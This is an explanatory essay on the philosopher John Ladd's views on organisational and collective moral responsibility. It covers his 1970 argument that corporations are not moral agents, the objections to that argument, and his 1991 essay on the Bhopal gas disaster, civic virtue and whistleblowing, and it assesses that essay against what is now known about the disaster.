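# John Ladd on Collective Responsibility and Technological Disaster

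## Who was John Ladd, and why did he deny that organisations can be moral agents?

John Ladd was a moral philosopher at Brown University who wrote about what people owe one another when they act through institutions such as corporations, government bureaux and professions. In 1970 he argued that a corporation cannot have moral responsibilities. In 1991, writing about the gas leak at Bhopal in India, he argued that responsibility for technological disasters extends to every citizen. The two claims are connected because, if organisations cannot bear moral responsibility, people have to bear it.

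Ladd's early papers had little to do with organisations. Philosophie.ch's *John Ladd*, a partial bibliography, begins with a 1949 article on value judgements and emotive meaning, followed by work on free will and the sense of duty. By 1970 he was writing on legal and moral obligation for the yearbook of the American Society for Political and Legal Philosophy, which lists him as a former Secretary-Treasurer and President. The Monist published his *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations* (1970). Most of what philosophers of business have since argued with him about comes from that paper.

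He then turned to the professions, and in "The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics" he attacked the written codes that engineers' and doctors' associations adopt. He argued that such codes "confuse ethics with law-making" (quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, *Objections to and Mischievous Side Effects of Codes of Ethics*, 2015), because ethics is a matter of deliberating and arguing, while a code sets rules to be enforced. In 1982 he published two papers on responsibility in organisations and in engineering, and in 1989 a chapter on computing.

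### Collective responsibility and many hands

People know roughly how to ask who is responsible when one driver runs down one pedestrian, but they are much less sure how to ask it about a company, a crowd or a ministry. Philosophers call this subject collective responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) describes the usual sense of the term, which attributes both the causing of a harm and the blame for it to a group, as distinct from the individuals in it. The main dispute in the field is whether this makes sense. The term also has a forward-looking use, which leaves blame aside and concerns who can be expected to repair a harm and prevent the next one.

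In a 1970 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg described four kinds of collective responsibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* summarises. In the first, a whole group is punished for what a few members did, as when a navy cancels shore leave for an entire crew. In the second, every member has the same fault but only some do damage, as when many people drive home drunk and one of them hits somebody. In the third, each member contributes to the harm, as in a mob. In these three cases, an investigator could in principle determine what, if anything, each member did wrong. In the fourth, the fault belongs to the group and does not divide among its members. Feinberg's example was a train robbery in which one armed man holds up a carriage full of passengers. Together they could have overpowered him, but nobody can fairly blame any single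 passenger for failing to charge a loaded gun, so any failure belongs to the passengers as a group.

Even when fault can be divided among individuals, each person's share need not shrink as more people take part. Michael Zimmerman, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, imagined several people pushing a boulder off a cliff onto a car. If each pusher's responsibility shrank as others joined in, a would-be killer could reduce his guilt by recruiting helpers. Zimmerman concluded that every willing participant is fully responsible.

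All this is harder to apply in large organisations because of the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. If a designer drew the part, a manager cut the test budget and an inspector signed the form, each can blame the others. Responsibility for omissions is even harder to settle. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* observes that beating someone with a bat is wrong whether one is alone or in a mob, but that it is much less clear when a bystander has to step out of the crowd and stop the beating, or warn the public about a dangerous technology. But in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, the engineering ethicist Davis (2010) treats "many hands" as one of seven bad arguments for excusing engineers, all of which leave out the fact that people can take responsibility on themselves.

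One tempting way out is to forget about the hands and hold the organisation responsible. Ladd's 1970 paper tries to block it.

### The argument of 1970

Ladd wrote about formal organisations, which are bodies, such as corporations and government bureaus, that people have deliberately structured to attain specific goals. He took an ideal of how such bodies make decisions from the management theory of his day and asked what would follow if they lived up to it. Thomas Donaldson, a philosopher of business, discussed the resulting view in *Corporations and Morality* (1982) and called it the "structural restraint view" because, on this view, a corporation's structure keeps it from acting morally. Ladd's reasoning has five steps.

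1. A corporation is a formal organisation, and its goals (profit, growth, market share) define what it is for.
2. Its decisions belong to the organisation and not to the officials who make them. A manager who signs for the company decides in a role, and anyone else in that role with the same information ought to decide the same way.
3. Such a decision is rational if it is an effective means to the organisation's goals. Inside the organisation there is no other test of a good decision.
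4. Moral considerations therefore carry no weight of their own. They come in only as facts about the surroundings, in the way that the price of steel does.
5. A moral agent has to be able to act on moral reasons as moral reasons. A formal organisation cannot, so it is not a moral agent.

Suppose a broadcaster is considering pornographic films for its late-night schedule, and viewers write in to say that pornography degrades the people who appear in it. On Ladd's model the executives, so long as they act as executives, must treat this objection as a question of how many subscribers will cancel and whether the advertisers will leave. If the cancellations would cost more than the films would earn, the company drops the films. It would have done the same if the viewers had complained that the films were dull, though an outsider might attribute the decision to conscience. If the films would earn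 more than they cost, the company shows them, even though the viewers' objection is just as sound.

Ladd described organisations as playing a "language game", Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase for a practice whose rules fix what counts as a move in it. A chess player, for example, cannot justify a move by appealing to what the bishop deserves. Soares's *Corporate Versus Individual Moral Responsibility* quotes a passage in which Ladd says that words like "honest, courageous, considerate, sympathetic" are similarly missing from the vocabulary of the organisational game. On this view, someone who is indignant at a corporation for its dishonesty has misunderstood what sort of thing it is.

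Soares reads this as agreement with those who think that corporations are mere abstractions and only individuals are real. That seems to miss how Ladd differs from older opponents of collective responsibility, who denied that groups act at all. Max Weber, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, held that groups cannot think or form intentions, and R. S. Downie held that they make no moral choices and so have no moral faults. Ladd can grant that organisations make decisions, even highly rational ones. He objects that those decisions leave room for only a certain kind of reason.

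In the passage that Soares quotes, Ladd's complaint also covers an organisation's representatives when they act in their official capacities. An accountant may be honest, but in her official role honesty matters only where it serves the firm's goals. She therefore has two standards and no rule for choosing between them. In the abstract of *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations*, Ladd called this dilemma one source of alienation in industrial society.

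### Objections, and the opposite view

David Ozar objected that an organisation could adopt moral goals. A formal organisation's goal doesn't have to be profit by definition; a company could write fair treatment of its workers into its charter, and fairness would then count in its decisions. A defender of Ladd can answer that fairness would count for the wrong reason. It would matter only because it was one of the company's goals, and would stop mattering if the company dropped that goal. If Ladd's third step is right, even a relief charity with an admirable goal has no internal reason against lying to donors whenever lying would feed more people.

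Kenneth Goodpaster replied to Ladd that organisations can change their own rules. Chess players, as players, cannot change the rules of chess, but a board of directors can revise its company's policies, including those that determine which considerations count. Ladd's defender then has to ask why the board makes the change. If it does so because the new policy is profitable, nothing has changed. If it does so because the old policy was cruel, the directors have stepped outside the game, and they seem to be the moral agents. That is a decent answer, but people step outside the game in this way rather often, and a theory that never counts their doing so as organisational conduct risks being true by definition.

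Donaldson's own objection does more damage because it challenges the first premise of Ladd's argument rather than its logic. Not every corporation fits the model of a formal organisation. Many have vague or conflicting goals, and in some, managers argue about right and wrong in meetings and act on the outcome. Donaldson proposed that a corporation can count as a moral agent if it can use moral reasons in making decisions, and if its way of deciding controls its policies and rules as well as its individual acts. Firms may differ in whether they meet these conditions. Ladd could say that he was describing an ideal, as his title indicates. But then his conclusion holds for an organisation only to the extent that it works as the ideal prescribes, which would have to be checked in each case.

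The philosopher Peter French held the opposite view, that corporations are full moral persons. He distinguished aggregates from conglomerates. An aggregate, such as the crowd at a road accident, is only the people in it, and any blame falls on them individually. A conglomerate, such as a university or a large company, has procedures for making decisions and admitting members, and it remains the same body as its members come and go. As Axeman (1990) explains in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility*, French built on this distinction by arguing that every corporation has a "corporate internal decision structure". This consists of lines of authority and rules of procedure and policy for recognising a decision as the company's. On his account, when people reach a decision through that structure and for the company's reasons, the company has acted intentionally. French thought that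 anything able to act intentionally is a moral person, so the company is answerable for what it does.

French and Ladd have a surprising amount in common. Both look at an organisation's structure and find decisions there that belong to the organisation itself. They disagree about what a moral agent needs. French thinks it is enough to have reasons and act on them, while Ladd thinks the reasons must also be of the right kind. The broadcaster seems a fair test because it plainly has a policy and purposes, yet the wrongness of degrading people never enters its deliberations. French's account shows that the broadcaster acted on purpose, but does not by itself show that it could have responded to a moral reason.

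Manuel Velasquez criticised French on different grounds. He argued that an intentional act requires one being that both forms the intention and carries it out with its own body, which a company cannot do. In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* he called the belief in corporate moral responsibility "a dangerous organicism". Axeman agrees with Velasquez, and assigns legal responsibility to the corporation and moral responsibility to the people who make its decisions. Goodpaster tried to avoid the question of whether a corporation is a person. His "principle of moral projection" applies the standards we use for a responsible individual to company policy. The dispute was still going in 2024, when Lars Moen published "Against Corporate Responsibility".

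### Control from outside, and the papers of 1982

Donaldson concluded that if Ladd was right about at least some organisations, those organisations have to be controlled from outside, as dangerous machines are with guards, cut-off switches and inspections. Laws, licences and fines work on a corporation because they change what serves its goals. Ladd also held that organisations have no moral rights, so coercing one does it no moral wrong.

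The obvious body to control formal organisations is a government agency, but that is a formal organisation too. If it works as Ladd's ideal prescribes, it will pursue only the goals somebody has given it. So there must be people behind the regulators who care whether anyone gets hurt.

Ladd's two papers of 1982 are about such people. "Collective and Individual Moral Responsibility in Engineering" (Ladd, 1982) addressed the question to engineers in a magazine of their professional institute. His definition of moral responsibility comes from the other paper, "Philosophical Remarks on Professional Responsibility in Organizations", in the *International Journal of Applied Philosophy*, which defines it roughly as "the concern of people for people". Davis quotes this phrase but disputes that it names a separate kind of responsibility. Davis also credits Ladd with apparently being the first to distinguish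 accountability, the duty to give an account of what one has done. Ladd regarded accountability as a merely organisational notion.

On this definition, a person has a responsibility because of her situation, whereas she acquires an obligation by making a promise or signing a contract. Ladd wrote that one person has moral responsibilities that another lacks chiefly because of a difference of power, by which he usually meant "superior knowledge and ability to affect outcomes". An engineer who knows that a safety valve is too small, and who could get it changed, is responsible for doing something about it even if valves are another department's job.

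## What does Ladd's essay on Bhopal argue?

Late on 2 December 1984, an operator at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, a city of about a million people in central India, noticed a small leak of methyl isocyanate and rising pressure in a storage tank. The factory used this poisonous chemical to make Sevin, a common pesticide. Around one in the morning a safety valve gave way, and a cloud of gas escaped over the city. Broughton (2005) writes in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* that most of those who died immediately lived in the poor settlement beside the plant, and that the hospitals did not know exactly which gas they were dealing with. Union Carbide India Limited ran the factory. Union Carbide Corporation, an American chemical company, owned 50.9 per cent of Union Carbide India Limited (Supreme Court of India, 2023), and the Indian government owned 22 per cent. Union Carbide Eastern,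 the American parent's Hong Kong subsidiary, managed the Indian company directly, according to Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024).

Estimates of the death toll range from about 5,300 to 30,000, and the lowest come from the authorities. Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* gives the official record as 5,295 dead and 568,292 injured. According to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court's Curative Order*, India's government used the same death toll when it asked the Supreme Court for more compensation, and complained that the original settlement had assumed only 3,000 deaths. But Rachna Dhingra, a survivors' campaigner, told the Deccan Herald that the government had put the toll at 15,248 in another petition to the same court. The New Indian Express' *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) reported at least 5,479 deaths.

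Higher figures generally include people who died years later. Broughton gives at least 3,800 immediate deaths, up to 10,000 in the first few days, and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. ABC News' *Today in History* (2026) puts the total at 15,000 to 20,000, and Amnesty International at more than 22,000. The highest figure, up to 30,000, comes from *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*, a study of children born to survivors. Many people fled Bhopal after the leak and never returned, so researchers lost track of them.

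### The exchange of blame

Ladd's "Bhopal: An Essay on Moral Responsibility and Civic Virtue" was published in the *Journal of Social Philosophy* in 1991. It starts with the response to the disaster in newspapers and magazines, which had filled up with what Ladd calls "blame rhetoric". Americans and Indians blamed each other, as did the company and the government, and so did groups with an interest or an ideology to defend.

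The record supports Ladd's account. Broughton describes how Union Carbide Corporation tried to blame its Indian subsidiary, saying that the subsidiary had built and run the plant, and how it put forward stories of sabotage by Sikh extremists or disgruntled workers, which independent sources disputed. The local government had known about safety problems at the plant but had been reluctant to press a struggling employer, so there was a case for blaming it too. The dispute over blame continued after Ladd's essay appeared. The Dow Chemical Company, which bought Union Carbide in 2001, told Amnesty International that it "never owned or operated the plant". The New Indian Express reported that survivors' groups marched to the derelict factory on 3 December 2026 and burnt an effigy of Dow.

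Some of these charges may well be true, and Ladd does not have to deny them. His argument depends on the fact that nearly every charge also serves as a defence of someone else. Blaming the subsidiary defends the parent company, and blaming a saboteur defends both companies. People who otherwise disagree thus share the assumption that responsibility for the disaster belongs to someone in particular, and that identifying who it is absolves everyone else. Ladd asks where that assumption comes from and whether it suits an accident like Bhopal. He thinks the question is urgent because he regards Bhopal as typical of a new kind of catastrophe created by high technology.

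### Normal accidents

Ladd calls this sort of catastrophe a "normal accident", a term from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed the idea from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Perrow held that a system will sooner or later produce such an accident if it is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event leads quickly to the next, leaving little opportunity for anyone to step in.

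Suppose a pump keeps a house's basement dry when it rains, and an alarm sounds if the pump stops. Both run off the same electrical circuit as an old freezer. One wet night the freezer short-circuits and trips the breaker, so the pump stops and the alarm stays silent. The family had thought about a broken freezer, which would spoil some food, and about a broken pump, which would set off the alarm, but never about the two together. This unexpected interaction between parts that seemed unrelated is an example of interactive complexity. The water ruins the boiler within an hour, and the lack of time to step in is an example of tight coupling. If a drainage pit could have held a day's rain, somebody would have noticed the dead freezer at breakfast and reset the breaker in time.

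Nobody in this story did anything that looked dangerous the day before. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because systems of this kind make "multiple and unexpected interactions of failure" inevitable, not because the accidents happen often (quoted in Murata, 2006, *From Challenger to Columbia*). Extra protection does not remove the problem, because each new device is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. The family could also buy a backup battery for the pump, then trust it so much that they stop going down to check.

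Ladd approaches moral responsibility by comparing normal accidents with disasters that people start and with natural disasters. The comparison seems useful because normal accidents fit neither of the other categories well. When someone poisons a reservoir, it makes sense to look for the culprit. Looking for one after an earthquake flattens a town would be superstition, though earthquakes kill many more people where builders have ignored the building code. In a normal accident, people designed, built and ran everything that failed, so it would be wrong to treat the outcome as bad luck. Yet nobody chose the outcome, and perhaps nobody made a mistake large enough to account for it. People who recognize only crimes and natural disasters will either look for a culprit or accept the accident as bad luck.

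Perrow's theory still leaves room for responsibility, because it holds that an accident is inevitable only given a certain kind of system. People decide whether to have that system, how much poison to keep in it and who lives near it. Bhopal may not have been a normal accident, since several of the plant's safety devices were out of service that night. Ladd takes it to be one, but his question about responsibility requires only that some disasters are of this kind.

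### Two concepts of responsibility

Ladd argues that "responsibility" has two meanings and that people blaming one another use only one of them. Murata, a philosopher at the University of Tokyo, explains the distinction, citing pages 81 and 82 of Ladd's essay.

Negative responsibility, which Ladd also calls job-responsibility or task-responsibility, is narrow and legal in spirit. If a task is mine and I fail to do it, I am to blame. This responsibility is also exclusive, because giving the task to me takes it away from you, so it matters as much to establish who is *not* responsible as who is. Ladd illustrates it with the everyday remarks "It's my job, not his" and "It's his job, not mine".

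Positive responsibility is broad and moral. It is concern for other people's welfare, and so continues Ladd's 1982 definition of moral responsibility as the "concern of people for people". Unlike negative responsibility, it does not necessarily bring blame when someone fails in it, and one person can have it without excluding anyone else. People try to get out of negative responsibility, but Ladd calls positive responsibility "something that good people are ready and willing to acknowledge and to embrace".

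Suppose a manhole is left open in a busy street, and the city's roads department has the job of covering it. A dozen pedestrians notice the hole and walk round it, and then a child falls in. In the negative sense, only the department was responsible, and each pedestrian can truthfully say that manholes are not his job. In the positive sense, every pedestrian had a responsibility to do something, if only to drag a crate across the hole and telephone the city. The department's responsibility did not cancel theirs, and the twelfth pedestrian cannot excuse himself by pointing out that eleven others had already walked past. But if one of the twelve was carrying an injured man to hospital, we would not blame her for hurrying by, even though the danger to the child concerned her as much as anyone.

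Open Textbooks for Hong Kong illustrates the negative concept with a story about Bhopal. After the disaster, somebody asked a worker why he had not followed safety procedures and closed a valve he had seen open. He replied that closing it was a job for the next shift. If the story is accurate, he may have been right about the rota. The textbook grants that he may not have been morally at fault but still finds something lacking in his response, and Ladd's vocabulary allows for both judgments.

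Because positive responsibility is not exclusive, many people can have the same responsibility at once. It is close to nonsense under the negative concept to say that everyone in a city is responsible for the safety of a chemical plant, because a task that belongs to everybody is no particular person's job. The statement is consistent under the positive concept. Ladd therefore arrives at collective responsibility, by which he means that a large part of the population can be responsible for the same thing.

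Ladd's idea differs from Feinberg's four kinds of collective responsibility, which all concern fault or punishment for something a group has done or failed to do. It is closer to the forward-looking use of the term, because it concerns what people should care about before anything has gone wrong. Zimmerman's boulder-pushers offer a parallel, since Ladd holds that a person's responsibility for safety does not shrink when others share it.

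The distinction between negative and positive responsibility also clarifies the exchange of blame. If people think of responsibility only in the negative sense, they can clear themselves by showing that another party was responsible, so they have reason to keep accusing one another. After a normal accident this can go on indefinitely, because there may be no single failure big enough to settle the matter. Under the positive concept, an accusation may still be true, but it does not clear the accuser. Union Carbide and the government could both have been right about each other, and this would not have excused anyone from caring about the people next to the plant.

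### Civic virtue and whistleblowing

Ladd uses the term "civic virtue" for positive responsibility considered as a trait that people ought to have. According to Murata, it is a moral virtue because concern for the welfare of others, or humanity, is an essential part of it, and it is civic because everyone should show this concern in dealing with other people, whatever their occupation.

Ladd applies this most directly to whistleblowing, which means reporting a danger or a wrong that an organisation would rather keep quiet (p. 90). He thinks the usual attitude to whistleblowers shows "how far we have gone in turning our values upside down". Everybody ought to be concerned about safety, yet society has banished that concern to "the private realm of heroes, troublemakers and nuts". People assume that individuals may choose whether to call attention to a hazard and must bear the risk if they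 do. Ladd replies that calling attention to hazards should be "a duty incumbent on all citizens as responsible members of society", and that civic virtue is required of everyone, not only of saints and heroes.

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but goes beyond what duty requires, like running into a burning house to save a stranger. Praising whistleblowers as heroes treats whistleblowing as supererogatory, which implies that everyone else's silence was acceptable. Ladd instead counts whistleblowing among the ordinary duties of a citizen. Although he does not say so in this passage, his view makes it hard to defend letting whistleblowers lose their careers for their warnings, since we do not usually expect people to ruin themselves by doing what everyone is bound to do.

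The word "duty" conflicts slightly with what Ladd wrote nine pages earlier, that failing in positive responsibility does not necessarily bring blame. People who neglect a duty usually deserve blame. The two passages are consistent if "necessarily" means that such a failure brings blame in some cases but not all. A clerk who has a vague suspicion about a storage tank, and who would lose her home if she lost her job, may have a duty to speak and a decent excuse for keeping silent. A manager with an alarming test report in his drawer has no such excuse. On this reading, people can be blamed for failing in positive responsibility, but the responsibility does not depend on blame. The reason to speak up is that people may get hurt, whether or not anyone ever holds an inquiry.

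Another difficulty is that citizens differ widely in what they know. Few people in Bhopal could have said what methyl isocyanate was, let alone warned anyone about it. Ladd's 1982 papers suggest a reply, since he held there that a person's moral responsibilities vary with their knowledge and ability to affect outcomes. Everyone can then share the same concern but have different responsibilities. An operator who finds a faulty valve has to report it. A neighbour who knows nothing about valves might ask what is in the tanks, or support the operator if the company tries to dismiss him.

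Ladd's argument extends beyond the engineering profession, though it is natural to read it as advice to engineers. An anthology on Routledge's list reprints the essay alongside studies of the DC-10 airliner and the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Pariso (2015), in *Bhopal and Engineering Ethics*, concludes that the individual engineers mostly acted ethically, and that their actions failed to prevent the disaster for structural reasons. If he is right, professional conscience may not have been lacking at Bhopal, and a stricter ethic for engineers alone would probably not have saved the people living beside the plant. This gives some support to Ladd's wider scope, although Pariso calls for coordinated changes at several levels, including the way engineers think of their own work, and does not rely on the virtue of citizens in general.

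### Persons or organisations?

In 1970 Ladd denied that a formal organisation can be a moral agent, yet in 1991 he wrote about collective responsibility. The best explanation is that he had not changed his mind and used "collective" to refer to many people, not to an agent made up of them. On this reading, when a large part of the population is responsible for the same thing, each person in it is responsible, and no further body has the responsibility in their place.

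Ladd's wording supports this. The concern for safety should motivate "all of us", the duty falls on "all citizens", and those who embrace responsibility are "good people". None of these phrases describes a company or a ministry. The definition of positive responsibility also supports it, because concern for the welfare of others means caring about them for their own sake, which a formal organisation cannot do, according to the 1970 argument. An organisation can easily bear negative responsibility, since a court can assign it a task and fine it for failing. So when Americans and Indians argued over whether the company or the government was responsible, they were using the negative concept. Ladd complains that they neglected positive responsibility, which only people can bear.

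Ladd's 1970 paper may explain how the "troublemakers and nuts" on page 90 of the Bhopal essay get their reputation. If an employee speaks up because the neighbours might die, the organisation's language game has no place for her reason, and her colleagues are likely to see her as a nuisance or a crank. In 1970 Ladd left such an employee torn between two standards, but by 1991 he seems to have decided that she is a citizen before she is an official, and that her job does not suspend the duty to warn.

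Murata goes further and attributes civic virtue to organisations as well as individuals. This appears to be his own addition. Ladd could accept it as shorthand for an organisation full of people who care about safety, but he could not accept it literally without giving up his 1970 argument.

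## Does the argument of the Bhopal essay hold up?

Ladd took Bhopal to be a normal accident, the kind that complex and tightly coupled systems eventually produce. Much of what people have since learned about the plant points instead to a failing business that had stopped maintaining its equipment.

### What caused the leak

No one disputes that water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate and reacted with it, or that the plant released about 40 tonnes of the chemical into the air. *Exportation of Risk* (Murphy-Medley, 2001) describes a plant that had lost money for several years and cut many of its production and maintenance staff. Some supervisors had no training with methyl isocyanate. A teaching scenario in the same work, fictional but based on real events, lists the equipment faults. The refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cold was off. So were the scrubber, which should have neutralised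 escaping gas, and the flare tower, which should have burnt whatever got past the scrubber. The reserve tank, meant for overflow, already contained methyl isocyanate. The last defence, a curtain of water, could not reach the height at which the gas came out.

How the water got in is less certain. Broughton thinks a faulty valve apparently let in water meant for cleaning pipes. Union Carbide's official explanation, as Jasanoff (2009) notes in *Restoring reason*, was sabotage by a disgruntled employee. But sabotage would explain only how the water got in, not why the devices that should have dealt with the reaction were off, full or too short. A plant that stores so much poison should be able to withstand sabotage by one employee.

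Davis takes up a useful point from Joel Feinberg. Any accident has many causal factors, and which of them people call "the cause" depends on why they are asking. People who want to assign blame look for a person who acted freely and knew better, such as a saboteur. To prevent the next leak, they would look for whatever can be changed, starting with the refrigeration unit, whether or not there was a saboteur.

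Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in early 1984, months before the leak, so Ladd had to apply the theory to Bhopal himself. Others read the disaster the same way. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of the book's new edition, names Bhopal among the disasters that bore out Perrow's warnings "perfectly". Perrow disagreed in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry from about 2001. It lists Bhopal with Chernobyl, the *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, all of which he had reviewed in the afterword to the 1999 edition. He wrote that "none of these were truly system accidents", his other name for normal accidents. He argued that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in every case and that the accidents were clearly avoidable, whereas in the purest kind of system accident nobody does anything seriously wrong.

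This verdict may owe something to hindsight. Perrow reports that American safety inspectors declared Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it too leaked gas, then came back and found "an accident waiting to happen". But at Bhopal there were warnings before the disaster. According to Murphy-Medley, municipal officials objected in 1978 to the installation of the methyl isocyanate unit, and the state government overruled them. In 1982 a Union Carbide team surveyed the plant's safety and made recommendations that nobody followed up.

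So Ladd probably put Bhopal in the wrong category, and blame is largely appropriate after all. If managers knew that the refrigeration unit was off and left it off, trying to identify them is very different from looking for someone to blame for an earthquake. A critic could add that if everyone at the plant had done their jobs, the equipment would have worked and nobody would have needed civic virtue.

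That seems too quick, because the company had been cutting jobs. When a firm cuts a maintenance job, some of its tasks may be left to nobody, and everyone who remains can truthfully say that a broken gauge is not their job. The person most likely to report the gauge is someone who cares whether the plant's neighbours live. Such neglect is itself a failure of concern, so Ladd can be right that concern was missing at Bhopal even if he was wrong about what kind of accident it was.

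Perrow's later thinking also helps Ladd in one respect. Bhopal led Perrow to ask why there had been only one such catastrophe, when hundreds of chemical plants could have produced one. The American government had counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential. He concluded that a leak becomes a catastrophe only if many other things also go wrong. The wind has to blow the wrong way, and people have to be living close by in flimsy houses, with no warning and no idea what the gas is. Most of these conditions lay outside the factory gates. Careless operators had not settled thousands of people beside the fence or left the city without an emergency plan. Ladd's wider notion of responsibility covers this part of the disaster, which an inquiry limited to the plant's staff would miss.

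### A duty that belongs to everyone

If everyone in Bhopal was responsible for the safety of the plant, perhaps nobody was going to do anything about it. Six tenants in a shared house can all hear a smoke alarm chirping for a new battery and leave it for a month, even though none of them wants to die in a fire. Ladd's view also seems to make a resident asleep beside the fence as responsible as the plant manager, which would be grotesque.

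Ladd's 1982 point that responsibility grows with knowledge and power covers the manager and the resident. It is harder to apply to people who have one without the other, as some did at Bhopal. Murphy-Medley writes that the instruments were so unreliable that workers commonly detected leaks by the burning in their eyes. They knew something was wrong but could not order repairs. The American parent company had to approve the budget and all major decisions, but its executives were on another continent. Ladd gives no rule for such cases. A natural extension of his view is that people who know of a danger must report it to those with the power to act, who must also ask about dangers themselves. Deliberately avoiding information about the gauges would then not reduce an executive's responsibility.

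The smoke alarm is a harder case, because the six tenants have equal power. A rota usually works, because it makes the battery one person's job. Ladd can accept this. People who care about fires will draw up a rota, and their concern will still be useful in the week when the tenant on duty is away. But then much of the effect of positive responsibility comes from people creating negative responsibilities. Ladd makes those sound mostly like a way of shutting other people out, but they also help groups get tasks done.

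Aviation offers some evidence for and against Ladd's argument. Passages from Perrow's book, copied out on the blog page *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), describe a TWA airliner that hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974 after its crew misinterpreted reports from air traffic control and had a confusing map. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots of the hazard through a scheme for reporting dangerous incidents, but TWA had no such scheme. The federal regulator had tried one in the late 1960s, supposedly without punishment for those who reported, but pilots and controllers did not support it. The next attempt put NASA in charge and guaranteed immunity except in extreme cases, and it drew more than 4,000 reports a year. This supports Ladd's suspicion that blame gets in the way of concern. It also suggests that concern is not enough without an organised way to act on it,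 since pilots presumably cared about avoiding such crashes before the NASA scheme existed.

### Davis's criticism

Davis denies that Ladd has found a separate moral sense of "responsibility". He distinguishes nine ordinary senses of the word, including cause, power, office, tasks and liability. In his view, Ladd's "concern of people for people" amounts at most to a set of tasks, such as taking others into account when one acts, and the law contains such tasks too. He adds that the law is flexible enough to hold people liable when they were not at fault, when the fault was an employee's, or merely because they signed a guarantee. Anyone who thinks moral responsibility is less flexible, or altogether different, has to argue for it, and Davis finds that nobody has established the difference.

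Davis himself thinks engineers acquire much of their responsibility by taking it on. A lawyer who loses a major case generally moves on, but engineers, according to Davis, consider it their business to study any disaster that seems to have come from their work and to report what they find, starting before anyone knows who was at fault. He thinks they accepted this duty as a profession, rather than having it imposed by nature or a court, and cites their codes of ethics as evidence.

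The two philosophers are closer than this suggests, because Ladd could have agreed with these points from Davis. Davis imagines a careful, sober driver who kills a cat that runs out from between parked cars. The driver is not at fault, but if he drives on as though the cat had nothing to do with him, he is a worse person than someone who stops. Davis also suggests that moral responsibility may have far less to do with punishment, compensation and blame than legal responsibility has, and that it is at least as much about holding ourselves responsible as holding others responsible.

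Ladd and Davis disagree about where responsibility comes from. Ladd thinks a person's situation is enough to create it, while Davis stresses accepting it. Davis's account has the advantage of being definite, because one can look up what a profession has promised. It is less helpful about people who have promised nothing, and most of the people who could have complained about the Bhopal plant were not engineers.

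Davis himself gives a case of this kind, in which a woman watches a child drown when she could have saved the child with little risk or trouble. She did not cause the death and had taken on no duty to prevent it, but we blame her, and Davis agrees that her ability to save the child is what matters. This is very close to Ladd's remark about power. It is also consistent with Davis's own view, since he claims only that engineers take on *much* of their responsibility. He seems to be right that Ladd does not need a tenth sense of "responsibility". Ladd's argument requires only that people can be responsible for a stranger's welfare before anyone has given them the job, and the drowning child is a good argument for that claim.

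### Compensation and verdicts

Survivors of the leak have wanted money, medical care and a finding of guilt, and the concern of their fellow citizens is a poor substitute for any of these. In 1989 Union Carbide settled out of court for $470 million, an average of about $820, before interest, for each person officially counted as dead or injured. The government was releasing the last instalment the week Jasanoff visited Bhopal in the summer of 2004. An activist told her that he would not consider the case closed until Warren Anderson, the company's chief executive in 1984, had served "at least one symbolic day behind bars".

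Anderson died in 2014 without standing trial in India. Jasanoff writes that the settlement ended the criminal case for good, but Murphy-Medley reports that it reopened after a change of government and that proceedings against Anderson and the American company were pending from 1992. In 2010 a court in Bhopal found seven former officials of the Indian subsidiary guilty of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to two years in prison. In 2023 India's Supreme Court rejected the government's request for more compensation.

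The survivors now complain mostly about tasks that somebody ought to be doing. Sharma (2026), in *Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, reports that around 150,000 victims are still under treatment, and that a committee found 92 per cent of posts vacant in the hospitals that treat them. Those patients need more negative responsibility, in the form of doctors whose job it is to see them and officials who will be in trouble if the posts stay empty.

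The survivors' organisations have made a similar demand about the clean-up. They want the state pollution board to disclose which toxic substances the disposal of the factory's waste put into the air, soil and water of Pithampur. According to IANS's *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors hold torch march, demand justice* (2026), 337 tonnes of hazardous waste left the factory in January 2025 for a disposal facility in Pithampur, which had incinerated it by June. According to The Hitavada's *All-faith prayer meet held on 42nd anniversary* (2026), the state's gas relief minister told an anniversary prayer meeting on 3 December 2026 that the waste was gone and that the public could suggest uses for the site.

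Ladd most plausibly meant positive responsibility to add to legal liability, not replace it. Some of his earlier work could suggest otherwise. The blog post *legalism and responsibility* (2008) describes a 1978 essay on medical ethics in which he attacked "legalism", the attitude that moral conduct is "a matter of rule following", and argued for an approach based on responsibility instead. But he was objecting to the use of law as a model for ethics, and someone can object to that and still want courts to do their work. Positive responsibility excludes nobody, so it cannot cancel a company's debt to the people it has harmed. Ladd's 1970 theory even makes liability indispensable, since it leaves little besides damages and fines that could influence a corporation.

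Even so, Ladd seems to underrate blame. At Bhopal, the accusers are among those who have shown the most civic virtue. Those who marched to the factory on the 42nd anniversary demanded treatment for survivors' children, as IANS's *MP* (2026) reports, and the organisers said many more young people took part than in earlier years. People born after 1984 have nothing to gain from shifting blame away from themselves. Jasanoff suggests that the lack of an agreed account has had one good effect, making the disaster impossible to forget.

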